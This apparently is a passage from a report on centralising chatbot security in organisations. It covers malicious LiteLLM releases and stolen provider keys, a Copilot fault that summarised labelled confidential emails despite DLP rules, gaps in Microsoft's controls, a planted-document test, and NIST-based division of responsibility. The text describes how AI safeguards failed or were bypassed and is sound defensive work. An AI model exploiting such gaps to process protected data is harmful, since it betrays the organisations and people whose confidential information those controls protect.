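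Attackers also watch widely used software. In April, LiteLLM disclosed an SQL injection flaw in the part of its gateway that checks keys. ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM Exposes Risk of Secret and Key* (2026) reports that attempts to exploit the flaw began about 36 hours later. Attackers reached database tables containing sensitive information, according to SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*.

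The malware and the flaw called for opposite responses. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", in which a company waits until a new version has been public for, say, three days before installing it. This would have kept out the March malware. But a company that waited three days after hearing about the April flaw before installing the fix would have given attackers a day and a half to use it. PyPI therefore advises companies to scan for known flaws as well, so that security fixes don't have to wait.

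Going back to an older version can expose customers to other flaws. After the March attack, LiteLLM told customers to use a safe version such as 1.82.6. That version contained no malware, but LiteLLM (2026) later listed it among the versions with the April flaw.

On 21 October LiteLLM released malware again, this time through its own release system. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that ended up in a public code repository in May. LiteLLM noticed and removed the file but didn't cancel the key, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Months later an attacker used the key to enter an internal tool and found a token there that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories. LiteLLM had concentrated its own keys much as a gateway concentrates its customers'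 keys.

Cornelißen reports that anyone who requested the latest official image that afternoon could get the malware, which also took model providers' keys from the gateway's database. Checking LiteLLM's signature wouldn't have helped, because LiteLLM's own system had signed the malicious version.

Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could access. A company that needs a week to replace its keys is therefore too slow. Companies can limit the loss beforehand by giving each department its own key with a spending limit, and by using keys that can call a model but can't read stored files. They should also practise replacing all their keys on the same day.

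### Ordinary flaws in smaller bots

Lilli's flaws didn't come from sharing a platform. Rajat Rai, a security director quoted by The Stack, calls them "classic" failures of application security. A three-person team building an HR bot could also leave an endpoint without a login, and would probably have no security specialist to notice. Separate bots might still limit what a thief could steal, since a café bot would mostly hold questions about lunch.

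A large security team can also miss such a flaw, as McKinsey's did. The team still helped once CodeWall had found the flaw, whereas a department running its own bot may have nobody to read such a report. McKinsey had published instructions for reporting vulnerabilities, its security chief replied the day after CodeWall's email, and the firm closed the unprotected endpoints that same day.

A bot with a narrow purpose can also collect a lot of private information. Wharton reports that in early 2026 the researcher Jeremiah Fowler found three databases without passwords from the customer service bots of Sears Home Services, an American appliance repair business. They contained 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings, some of which continued after the customer thought the call had ended. Wharton doesn't say who was responsible for the bots' security, so it's unclear from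 this case whether a central team would have prevented the leak.

Cheap automated attacks make neglected bots easier to find. At CodeWall's price of $20 per attack, an attacker could try all 40 of a company's bots for $800. The company could run the same tests for the same $800, but it would need a list of its bots and someone to fix the flaws.

Separate bots can also share a weakness by accident. If 40 departments each install LiteLLM, one malicious release may reach several of them, and security staff have to find every copy before they know which keys to replace. With a single gateway, they would know where to look but might have to replace every department's keys.

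## When Microsoft Copilot ignored a central rule on confidential emails

Attackers stole keys from LiteLLM's customers, but a shared control can also fail without an attack. In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot summarised confidential emails even though its customers had set a central rule to tell it not to use them.

Copilot is an AI assistant that answers questions using an organisation's own emails, files and chats. It had 15 million paid seats at the time, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), so one fault could affect many organisations.

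### One label and one rule

Suppose Ben, a manager, writes to HR about cutting two jobs in his team. Before sending it, he picks "Confidential" from a menu in Outlook. This attaches a *sensitivity label*, a tag that other Microsoft software can read.

The label alone may have no effect on Copilot. An administrator also has to use Purview, Microsoft's central console for protecting data, to create a DLP rule barring Copilot from processing anything with that label. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns administrators to check that this rule exists before they promise the legal department anything, because a file can be labeled "Highly Confidential" even if no Copilot rule covers that label.

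With the rule in place, Copilot may still list Ben's email among its sources, but it mustn't use the text. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, a blog for administrators, tested the rule with a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference to the project but couldn't disclose the content.

Every department that relies on this rule depends on Microsoft's code to apply it.

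### A month of summaries

Customers reported on 21 January 2026 that Copilot Chat, the assistant's chat window, was summarising emails despite their labels and DLP rules. Microsoft issued notice CW1226324 13 days later, on 3 February, and attributed the problem to a "code issue". The Stack, which saw a log of Microsoft's alerts, reports that the company began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the fault.

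The fix took more than two weeks to reach customers. Microsoft was still monitoring it on 19 February, and by 20 February it had reached most of the affected environments, according to TechInformed. Microsoft later said it had deployed the fix to enterprise customers worldwide.

The first notice, which described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", got little attention until the news site BleepingComputer reported on it two weeks later. An administrator who skimmed the notice might have expected clumsy summaries and would have had little reason to keep staff from using Copilot in the meantime.

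The fault affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Emails in the Inbox appear to have been safe, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that sent messages presumably include the incoming mail they answer. If HR's confidential reply was in Ben's Inbox, Copilot would not have read it there. But once Ben answered and quoted it, Copilot could have read the same words in Sent Items.

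Microsoft hasn't disclosed how many organisations or emails the fault affected, or when it began. Microsoft (2025) scheduled the first public preview of DLP rules for emails in Copilot for June 2025. If the fault existed from the start, it could have gone unreported for about seven months, but an update in January could just as well have introduced it.

The blog Microsoft 365 for IT Pros questions how Microsoft tests its software, since confidential emails end up in Sent Items and checking that folder is easy. The criticism seems fair, but customers could have run the same check, and the blog's author learned of the fault from a reader's comment.

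### May Ben read it, and may Copilot process it?

Microsoft replied that the fault gave nobody "access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This is probably true, because users had written the emails themselves and Copilot searches with the permissions of the person asking. NHS England's support site had also carried the notice. The NHS told BBC News that the emails stayed with the people who created them and that no patient information was exposed, and GMX repeats this.

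Access control lists already determined who could read the emails. The customers' DLP rule was meant to stop an AI system from processing them, even for the people who wrote them. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* makes the same distinction and calls Microsoft's reply true but irrelevant.

An organisation can have good reasons for such a rule. Suppose Ben asks Copilot to draft a cheerful update for his team about the next quarter. Copilot draws on his email to HR about job cuts and writes that the team will be "smaller and more focused". Ben skims the draft and sends it. His team learns about the job cuts, even though nobody broke into anything and Ben was entitled to read every word Copilot used.

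Or suppose a law firm has promised a client that no AI system will process the client's documents. The firm breaks that promise when Copilot summarises one, even if only the lawyer who wrote the document sees the summary.

Microsoft also said that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact". This was true of the access controls, but the DLP policies were intact only in the sense that nobody had changed the settings. According to Microsoft's own notice, Copilot was summarising emails even though a DLP policy was configured. The company did concede that Copilot had not behaved as designed, since it is meant to exclude protected content.

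Still, the failure would have been much worse if a stranger had read the emails. Microsoft didn't answer The Stack's question about whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries inside organisations, so we don't know whether anything like Ben's accident happened, or how often.

Ordinary encryption wouldn't have made up for the ignored rule. A label can encrypt an email and withhold the right to copy text from it, which normally stops Copilot from using the text. However, Microsoft explains that whoever encrypts an item always keeps that right, so Copilot can always return the item to them. The affected folders held emails that their own users had encrypted, so for most of these emails the DLP rule was probably the only control that could have kept Copilot from using the text.

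### Where each control applies

Copilot can also use labelled content even when everything works as Microsoft intends. Besides the DLP rule and encryption, Microsoft offers a label setting, BlockContentAnalysisServices, that stops Office applications from sending a file's content to Microsoft's online services for analysis. According to Microsoft's documentation, quoted by Bertram, this setting excludes the content from Copilot in the named Office applications, but the content "remains available" in Teams and Copilot Chat.

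The table follows Microsoft's 2026 documentation and Bertram's account of it from October.

| Where someone uses Copilot | DLP rule for labelled items | Label setting against content analysis | Encryption without the right to copy text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Chat | Applies | Doesn't apply | Applies |
| Word, Excel, PowerPoint | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Outlook | Not listed separately | Applies | Applies |
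| Channel Agent in Teams | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply in Teams | Checks only the person asking |

Channel Agent answers questions in a Teams channel, where every member can see the reply. It checks whether the person asking may copy text from an encrypted file, but doesn't check the other members' permissions. If someone asks about a file that only they and two others may open, the agent could summarise it for the whole channel. Microsoft warns the person asking that this could happen, and administrators can turn the agent off.

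Even the "doesn't apply" entries may not be exact. Practical 365's *Blocking Access to File Content in Different Ways* describes an older test of the label setting in which Copilot Chat could list the labelled documents but couldn't summarise them, which is stricter than Microsoft's wording suggests. The titles stayed searchable, so they could reveal secrets just as Lilli's file names could.

The DLP rule also has exceptions that apply in every application. Microsoft says it doesn't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 1 January 2025. If Ben's company planned a merger in December 2024, Copilot may summarise the emails about it, even if people labelled them correctly. The rule also doesn't check files that users upload into a prompt.

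Files stored on a laptop were another gap, because Copilot's software looked up a file's label through its web address in SharePoint or OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage services, and these files have no such address. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) describes a fix in which Word or Excel reads the label from the open file and passes it on. Microsoft expected to finish this by the end of June, but its documentation from that month still listed only SharePoint and OneDrive.

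Microsoft documented these gaps, unlike fault CW1226324, so a careful customer could plan around them. But like the gaps in Bedrock's baseline, they are easy to miss for anyone who sees only the rule. They also change over time, so an administrator's rule could gain coverage without any change to its wording. The DLP rule covered only Copilot Chat when it appeared in March 2025, and Microsoft extended it to the Office applications that May, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot to Office Apps* (2025).

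New products can open gaps again. Cowork is the part of Copilot that carries out long tasks across several applications. Its controls can differ from those in the rest of Copilot, so Microsoft documents them separately. In September 2026, Microsoft was still developing DLP for Cowork and planned a general release in October (Microsoft, 2026). A further control, for unlabelled sensitive files and emails, is due in January 2027, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026).

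### Configured and effective

A control is *configured* once an administrator has saved the right setting, but it is *effective* only if the products apply it. In January 2026, every affected organisation had configured the rule on confidential emails, and the Purview console would have shown nothing wrong.

A rule can be set but not yet enforced, even when nothing is faulty. *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working* (Redmond, 2026) describes setting up new rules, including one to stop Copilot from using emails from outside the organisation. The console showed that the rules had been distributed, but they took days to start blocking anything, although Microsoft's documentation allows up to four hours. Someone who set such a rule on Monday morning, just before uploading the plans for a takeover, might reasonably have believed that the plans were protected by that afternoon.

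Word, Excel and PowerPoint check the DLP rule when a user opens a file, so if Ben labels a document while he is working on it, Copilot can keep using it until he closes and reopens it.

The console can also omit a control that does work. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026) explains that administrators can set BlockContentAnalysisServices only by typing commands, and that the setting doesn't appear on the screen for editing labels. An administrator who relied on that screen couldn't see that the setting was on or learn why Copilot had stopped working in some files.

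### A test with planted documents

The simplest way to test whether a rule works is to plant a confidential document and ask Copilot for the contents. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, advises organisations to test how Copilot handles confidential content in both emails and documents. The Project Bunny email was such a test, though its author ran it only after the fix had arrived.

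A fuller version would put one labelled item in each place where staff keep confidential material:

- the Inbox, Sent Items and Drafts folders
- a SharePoint site and a OneDrive folder
- a laptop
- the files of a Teams channel

Each item describes a different invented project and contains one fact that nobody could guess. The fact goes in the body because Copilot is allowed to show titles. For example, the email in Sent Items might say that Project Heron will move to Utrecht on 14 May. The tester then asks each bot where Project Heron is moving. If a bot answers Utrecht, the rule has failed, and the project's name shows where the leaked item was stored.

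The planted fact has to be unguessable because Copilot may answer without using the protected document. When Practical 365 asked for the main points of a protected document, Copilot wrote a general overview from other sources, and none of the main strategies it listed were in the document. A tester who had planted something predictable, such as a plan to "reduce costs", could have seen it in an overview like that and mistaken it for a leak.

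A refusal is also weak evidence, since the bot may not have found the item. Practical 365 at first believed that a label was hiding some new documents, but the search index didn't include them yet. The tester should therefore plant a similar unlabelled item beside each labelled one, with its own project and fact. If the bot reveals the unlabelled item's fact but withholds the labelled one's, the rule is probably working. If it reveals neither, the test is inconclusive and the tester should repeat it later.

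Users can recognise a successful block fairly easily, since Copilot displays a message that it left out some relevant content because of organisational policy. Redmond (2026) reports in *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* that organisations can now choose where the link in that message leads.

Testing works better with two accounts. One should belong to the author of the planted items, because CW1226324 affected emails that users had written themselves, and a test run only from a colleague's account would have missed it. The other should belong to a colleague who has permission to read the shared items but didn't write them.

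Language models vary their answers, so the tester should ask each question several times. If a bot reveals a planted fact in one answer out of five, a tester who asks once will miss the leak 80% of the time, and one who asks ten times will miss it about 11% of the time. Seven locations and five bots make at most 35 combinations, or 70 with the twins, and software can test them all overnight.

The list of bots should include those the organisation built itself. A data loss prevention (DLP) rule for Copilot applies only to Copilot, so a departmental bot with its own index may still quote the same labelled file.

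The organisation should repeat the test after every update to a bot, a label or a rule. It can't always tell when an update has happened, because Microsoft releases changes gradually and customers can't see which ones have reached them. Running the test every night avoids this problem. A nightly test with a planted email in Sent Items would probably have caught the fault by 21 January at the latest, almost two weeks before Microsoft's notice.

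Before the first run, someone should write down the expected result for each combination. If Channel Agent summarises a labelled file, this is the behaviour Microsoft documents, and the organisation has to decide whether to accept it or switch the agent off. If Copilot Chat summarises a labelled email, this is a fault. The organisation can't repair Microsoft's code, so it also needs to decide in advance who may suspend Copilot. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros also recommends hiding whole SharePoint sites from Copilot, which is useful for files but would not have protected Ben's email.

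## Which controls to share and which to leave to departments

Microsoft's rule for confidential emails was a shared control, and one fault disabled it for many organisations at once. Other organisations share anything from a single filter to a whole chatbot, and they differ in which choices they leave to departments.

| Case | Shared part | Compulsory? | Departments' choices | Published results |
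|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's NVBot | Guardrails, login, monitoring | Not stated | Model, database, agents | Quality and speed of answers |
| Uber's gateways | Access to models and tools, redaction, filters | Tool policies are, for high-risk systems | Model, and which of their tools agents may use | Traffic and delay |
| Reddit's guardrail service | One detector | Not stated | What happens at each score | F1 of 0.97, at least 99% of checks within 25 milliseconds |
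| Singapore's Sentinel | Filters | Built into PlatformAI, otherwise optional | Filters and thresholds | Accuracy in four languages |
| AWS's baseline | Minimum guardrail | If the customer's central staff enforce it | Stricter rules | "Up to 88%" of harmful content blocked |
| GenAI.mil | Chatbot, models, security clearance | In the Navy | Stricter limits on data | Numbers of users and agents |
| USAi | Models, login, logs | No | Guardrails | Number of agencies |
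| McKinsey's Lilli | Whole chatbot | Not stated | Not stated | A serious flaw that testers missed for two years |
| LiteLLM | Gateway software | No | Almost everything, since customers run it themselves | Malicious releases in March and October 2026 |
| Microsoft Copilot | Rule against using labelled items | If the customer's administrators set it | Labels on their own files | A fault that lasted about a month |

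None of these organisations has published figures for leaks or hours spent on safety work from both before and after it began sharing controls. Most of the results describe one component, such as a filter's accuracy or a gateway's traffic. The case for sharing therefore rests largely on reasoning about costs and failures. A simple calculation for an imaginary company can test that reasoning.

### When sharing saves work

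Akkiraju and colleagues at NVIDIA and the engineers at Uber both give duplicated work as a reason for building a platform. Suppose a team in the imaginary company needs 6 person-weeks to build the safety controls for one bot. A platform would take 40 person-weeks to build, plus 1 to connect each bot. For *n* bots, separate controls take 6*n* person-weeks and the platform takes 40 + *n*. Both take 48 person-weeks for eight bots, and the platform takes less work for nine or more. With 20 bots, it takes 60 person-weeks instead of 120.

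More generally, sharing pays when

*n* > fixed cost of the platform ÷ (cost per separate bot − cost per connected bot)

Suppose maintaining the controls also takes 2 person-weeks a year for a separate bot and half a person-week for a bot connected to the platform. The platform needs upkeep too, and the break-even point over three years depends mostly on the amount of that upkeep.

| Yearly upkeep of the platform | Sharing pays from |
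|---|---|
| 10 person-weeks | 8 bots |
| 30 person-weeks | 14 bots |
| 90 person-weeks (about two full-time staff) | 33 bots |

Uber has more than 800 projects on its gateway, far above any of these numbers, but a firm with ten bots might not exceed them, especially if it wants someone on call at night.

Waiting time can matter even more. Suppose each bot saves its department one person-week of work each week it runs. If joining the platform delays each bot by four weeks, the company loses four person-weeks per bot. In the original example without maintenance, sharing then saves work overall only if the company has at least 41 bots.

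Shared controls that don't suit some bots also reduce the saving. With 12 bots, separate controls would take 72 person-weeks and the platform would take 52. But if the shared controls don't suit four of those bots, and their teams have to build their own as well, the total with the platform rises to 76. Uber's redactor was a poor fit for any team whose users asked about famous people.

A company can avoid most of the fixed cost by renting guardrails from a cloud provider. If setting them up takes 5 person-weeks, sharing them saves money once the company has a second chatbot, not counting the provider's fees.

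The result also differs between controls, so it makes more sense to do this calculation for each control than for the platform as a whole. Most large companies already have a central identity provider, so a shared login has almost no fixed cost and starts saving money very early. A check that compares answers with the parental leave policy may be useful to only one bot, in which case sharing it would never save money.

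### One flaw in 20 bots

The argument from consistency is that a shared control protects every bot equally well. It also fails equally for every bot. Suppose the imaginary company has 20 bots with separate controls, and each control has a 10% chance of developing a serious flaw in a given year. The company should expect 20 × 0.1 = 2 failures a year. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

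One shared control with the same 10% chance of failing also gives an expected two failures, but all 20 bots fail together 10% of the time and none fail the rest of the time.

| In one year | 20 separate controls | One shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of bots that fail | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that no bot fails | 12% | 90% |
| Chance that five or more fail | 4% | 10% |
| Chance that all 20 fail | Almost zero | 10% |

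Whether shared or separate controls are better depends on how the harm grows with the size of an incident. Some costs, such as hiring investigators and informing a regulator, are about the same for any incident. Separate controls lead to two incidents a year on average and a shared control to one every ten years, so sharing would save the company a lot on these costs. But a failure of the shared control could let a thief read all 20 bots' documents and combine them. The HR bot's pay data and the finance bot's plan for job cuts may together reveal who is about to leave, which neither would reveal alone.

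Sharing looks better if the platform team builds a better control than the departments would, which is plausible if only that team has a security specialist. If the shared control has a 3% chance of a serious flaw, the expected number of failures drops from 2 to 0.6. But a control that guards 20 bots is a more attractive target for attackers. If their extra effort raised the chance to 15%, the expected number of failures would be 3.

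Repair time can matter more than either. Expected exposure, in bot-days, is the expected number of failures times the days each flaw stays open. If each department takes 60 days to find and repair a flaw, separate controls give 2 × 60 = 120 bot-days a year. If the platform team takes 10 days, the shared control gives 2 × 10 = 20, even though it is no less likely to fail.

However, exposure begins when the flaw appears, not when somebody reports it. McKinsey repaired Lilli within hours of confirming the flaw, but its testers had missed it for more than two years. A shared flaw that stays open for two years would give an expected 1,460 bot-days of exposure, much more than 20 slow departments would. A company that shares a control should therefore spend some of the money it saves on looking for flaws in it.

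The calculation also assumes that separate controls fail independently, which they don't if many departments install the same software, such as LiteLLM. A shared flaw may not reach all 20 bots if the platform team releases each update to a few bots first, or if departments add local checks that work differently.

### NIST's three kinds of control

A company doesn't have to share a control entirely or not at all. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a catalogue of security and privacy controls called SP 800-53, which most US federal systems have to follow and other organisations may use. Its fifth revision dates from 2020, before ChatGPT, but its way of dividing responsibility suits chatbots well. It distinguishes three kinds of control:

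- A *common control* protects several systems, but somebody other than the systems' owners builds, tests and monitors it. NIST says that the systems *inherit* its protection.
- A *system-specific control* belongs mainly to the owner of one system and to the official who authorises that system's use.
- A *hybrid control* has a common part and a system-specific part. For example, an organisation may write one template for emergency plans, which each system's owner adapts.

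NIST expects common controls to save money, because many systems share the cost, and to make protection more consistent, but it warns that they can create a single point of failure. A system-specific control can be incompatible with the common ones, for instance if a department's own login keeps accepting an account after the central identity provider has closed it. With hybrid controls, the risk is that nobody knows who is responsible for which part.

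According to NIST, which kind a control should be depends on the organisation and can't be determined from the control's wording. Owners also have to examine a common control's settings, not just its name, to know whether it suits them, because two bots with the same personal-data filter can still treat a salary differently.

### Dividing the work

Most of a chatbot's controls are hybrid, since all departments can use the same software but the decisions it carries out depend on what each department knows.

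| Control | Kind | Platform team's part | Bot owner's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Common | Connects every bot to the identity provider | None, beyond offering no other login |
| Access rules | Hybrid | Passes on the user's identity and filters the search | Decides who may read each document and corrects wrong lists |
| Guardrails | Hybrid | Runs the baseline filters | Adds local checks and reports false positives |
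| Testing | Hybrid | Maintains attack questions and planted documents | Writes questions with known answers |
| Monitoring | Hybrid | Stores logs and looks for attacks | Reads complaints and looks for wrong answers |
| Incident response | Hybrid | Contains the fault and finds other affected bots | Corrects the answer and contacts the people harmed |
| Documents and instructions | System-specific | None | Keeps the policy pages and system prompt up to date |

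NIST names access control, logging and incident response among the good candidates for common controls, so a company could reasonably centralise more than this. The reason not to centralise more is that a platform engineer can make the search obey an access list but can't know whether a new payroll clerk should be on it. The HR department knows this and already makes such decisions for its paper files.

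Monitoring has the same limit. When an employee asked NVIDIA's NVInfo about the "RESS planning team", the software rewrote this as the "Resource Planning team". According to Shukla and colleagues, NVInfo records both versions of the question. Any engineer with access to the log could compare them, but only someone who knew that RESS stands for Real Estate & Site Services would recognise the mistake.

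The platform team can still help the owner find such cases. Few users rate their answers, so NVInfo's developers also track repeated questions and abandoned conversations. A central team could count these signals for every bot, remove personal details, and send each owner only the 20 worst conversations of the week, because an owner probably won't read 2,000.

The baseline should include guardrails that almost every department would want, such as a check for passwords. Filters for medical or sexual language are better left to individual departments, since HR has to discuss both.

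Testing before launch isn't enough for either party. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI, and said the proof supports a move to security based on continuous monitoring and updates. Gödel showed that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. In practice, a company has to keep funding the controls in both columns of the table after launch.

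### NIST's unfinished guidance for AI

NIST is adapting its catalogue to AI through *overlays*, which select controls for one kind of system and suggest settings for them. An overlay might suggest that an organisation scan for weaknesses after every significant change to a model. One of the five uses NIST plans to cover is an assistant built on a language model, which would include most departmental bots.

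The work is behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for public comment early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In January it issued only an outline. In it, NIST (2026) planned to release the first drafts in the quarter ending in June and the volume on generative AI after that, and hoped to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. On 20 October, the project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only the January outline. NIST had just renamed the project because an executive order tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

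The outline is about predictive AI, such as software that forecasts when a machine will break down or screens job applicants, but it still gives some idea of NIST's approach. It assumes that an organisation already has a full set of ordinary security controls, and suggests that AI systems can use its existing systems for access, configuration and scanning. This favours connecting chatbots to those systems over building a separate security system for AI.

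NIST also warns in the outline that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour, and asks organisations to analyse their effects. It would make sense to analyse changes to a guardrail's threshold too.

A company can start before the overlays are finished, and using them will be voluntary. NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few – suggestions" as they like. The outline doesn't sort its controls into common, hybrid and system-specific, so each organisation will have to do that itself.

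### Exceptions with an end date

Some departments, such as the bank's fraud team, will need less protection than the baseline gives, and somebody has to decide whether to allow these exceptions.

A senior manager responsible for both the platform team and the fraud team, such as the bank's head of operations, is a better choice to decide than either team alone, with advice from the security staff. People will blame the platform team for a leak but not for a stalled fraud case, so it has a reason to refuse too often, while the fraud team has a reason to approve too often. If the exception would let a bot show another department's data, that department should have to agree as well. The platform team can approve harmless exceptions itself, such as switching off a filter for rude language on the café bot.

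The approval for an exception should list the bot, the check, the reason, the person who approved it and any substitute check. It also needs an end date, or exceptions will pile up. If each of 20 bots gets two exceptions a year and nobody removes them, the company will have 120 after three years. If each exception expires after six months and nobody renews it, about 20 will be in force at any time. An exception should end sooner if the bot gets a new model, new documents or a new group of users, since the approver considered only the old ones.

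Restoring the baseline automatically could stop the fraud team's work in the middle of a case, so the software should warn the owner a month ahead to allow time to renew the exception or redesign the bot. If many departments request the same exception, the platform team should change the baseline.

### Who answers for a harmful reply

Suppose the HR bot tells Anna she has 10 weeks of parental leave when she has 16, and she goes back to work six weeks early. The HR team may have left an old policy in the index, the platform's search may have fetched the wrong page, or the model may have misread the right one. Anna can't tell which of these happened, and she shouldn't have to find out before someone helps her.

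HR, as the bot's owner, should be accountable to Anna in all these cases, because it chose to offer the bot and can correct her leave. HR can then ask the platform team for an explanation if that team's search was at fault, and the platform team can take up a model's failure with the vendor. This follows NIST's rule for hybrid controls, in which the provider of the common part is responsible for that part and the system's owner is responsible for the rest.

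Dividing controls between a shared platform and departments works only if every bot has an owner. The platform could require a named owner before a bot launches and check that name against the staff list every night. If the owner leaves the company, the department would have, say, two weeks to name a successor before the platform pauses the bot.

Responsibility is less settled when outside companies are involved. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a meeting in May with more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities. It lists several remaining tasks, including clarifying the responsibilities of the companies that develop models, the organisations that deploy them and the people who use them. Until such guidance exists, a company has to set out the division of responsibilities in its contracts. For instance, it might require a vendor to report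 a fault within a day, whereas Microsoft took 13 days with the Copilot fault.

### Who may stop a bot

A bot's owner, the platform team's on-call engineer and the security staff should each be able to stop the bot without asking anyone else. If it starts showing employees each other's salaries, the leak can get worse while someone looks for a manager. Restarting the bot can take longer, because the owner and whoever stopped it should first agree on what went wrong and run the test that would have caught the fault.

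People will respond to a problem more readily if they don't have to switch off the whole bot. The platform could offer separate switches for individual sets of documents, for actions such as sending emails, and for the whole bot. If a salary spreadsheet is the problem, an engineer can remove it from the search while employees still get answers about leave.

The switch for actions matters more as bots do more than answer questions. *From Guardrails to Governance* (Parwani, 2026) argues that filters on language can't govern what an AI system does, and that a central layer should check each action before it happens. Parwani is a head of product for AI security and gives no data, but the design is similar to Uber's second gateway and the one at the Chinese tourism company. With such a layer, a company could stop all its bots from sending emails within seconds of deciding to, while letting them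 continue to answer questions.

While a bot is switched off, a plain page with important telephone numbers, such as the crisis line, should replace it. The company should also practise switching bots off, since an engineer who has never done it may hesitate at three in the morning.

### Finding bots outside the platform

None of these rules protects a bot that the platform team doesn't know about. A company can look for such bots in several places:

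- invoices and expense claims from companies that sell models or chatbots
- network records of calls to model providers
- code that contains model providers' API keys
- the identity provider's list of connected applications

Invoices and network records each miss some chatbot use. If a marketing assistant pays for a chatbot with her own card and doesn't claim the expense, the company has no invoice. If she also uses it on her own phone, there may be no network record either.

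A company can estimate roughly how many bots it has missed by comparing two searches. Suppose invoices reveal 12 bots and network records reveal 15, with nine on both lists, for a total of 18 different bots. The network search found nine of the 12 bots in the invoices, or 75%. If it found 75% of all bots, there are 15 ÷ 0.75 = 20, so about two are still missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The method assumes that the two searches are independent, but neither would find a bot on a private phone, so the true number is probably higher.

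If the company punishes the first team that admits to having an unregistered bot, other teams will hide theirs. It could instead give teams two months to register their bots without penalty. The platform team would immediately cut off each bot's access to any confidential data it shouldn't see, then help the bot's owners connect it to the platform, apply for an exception or close it. The platform team should also ask the owners why they didn't use the platform.

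### When the central team is slow

Departments may avoid a platform because its staff take too long to review proposals. Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company in South-East Asia, manually reviews every new use of its model gateway. Its platform team has a good reason, since it wants developers to understand the risks. But a queue can grow quickly. For example, if departments propose three bots a week and the reviewers can handle two, 26 proposals will be waiting after half a year. The next one will wait 13 weeks, by which time the department could have built its own bot.

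Several organisations that don't sell such platforms have seen departments build their own tools when there was no central service. Uber's teams built their own connections for agents, for example, and CamoGPT spread through the Army. These cases support part of the objection, since they show that departments don't always wait for a central service. They don't show how many departments would leave a slow platform, and none of the organisations has published figures on that.

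There is also some evidence that departments will join a platform that helps them. Uber's customer support organisation chose the shared gateway even though it already had its own, and Commander White has seen Coast Guard staff give up unauthorised tools for authorised ones. Both accounts come from organisations with an interest in their own platforms, but neither organisation was trying to sell one.

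The company can shorten the queue by reviewing only risky bots by hand. If half the proposals use only public documents and take no actions, software can check those against a list of conditions. The reviewers then receive 1.5 proposals a week, fewer than the two they can handle. Singapore similarly exempts work within an approved platform's limits from further review.

For the other bots, the platform team could promise an answer within ten working days. If the team missed the deadline, the department could start a trial with public documents and a few users, but would still need approval before adding confidential documents such as payroll records.

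A faster review won't help with a department that dislikes the controls themselves, but the company can force bots to use the gateway by blocking direct calls from its network to model providers. It should do so only once the platform works well enough for ordinary tasks. Otherwise, employees may move the same work to their own phones, where the company can't check or log it.
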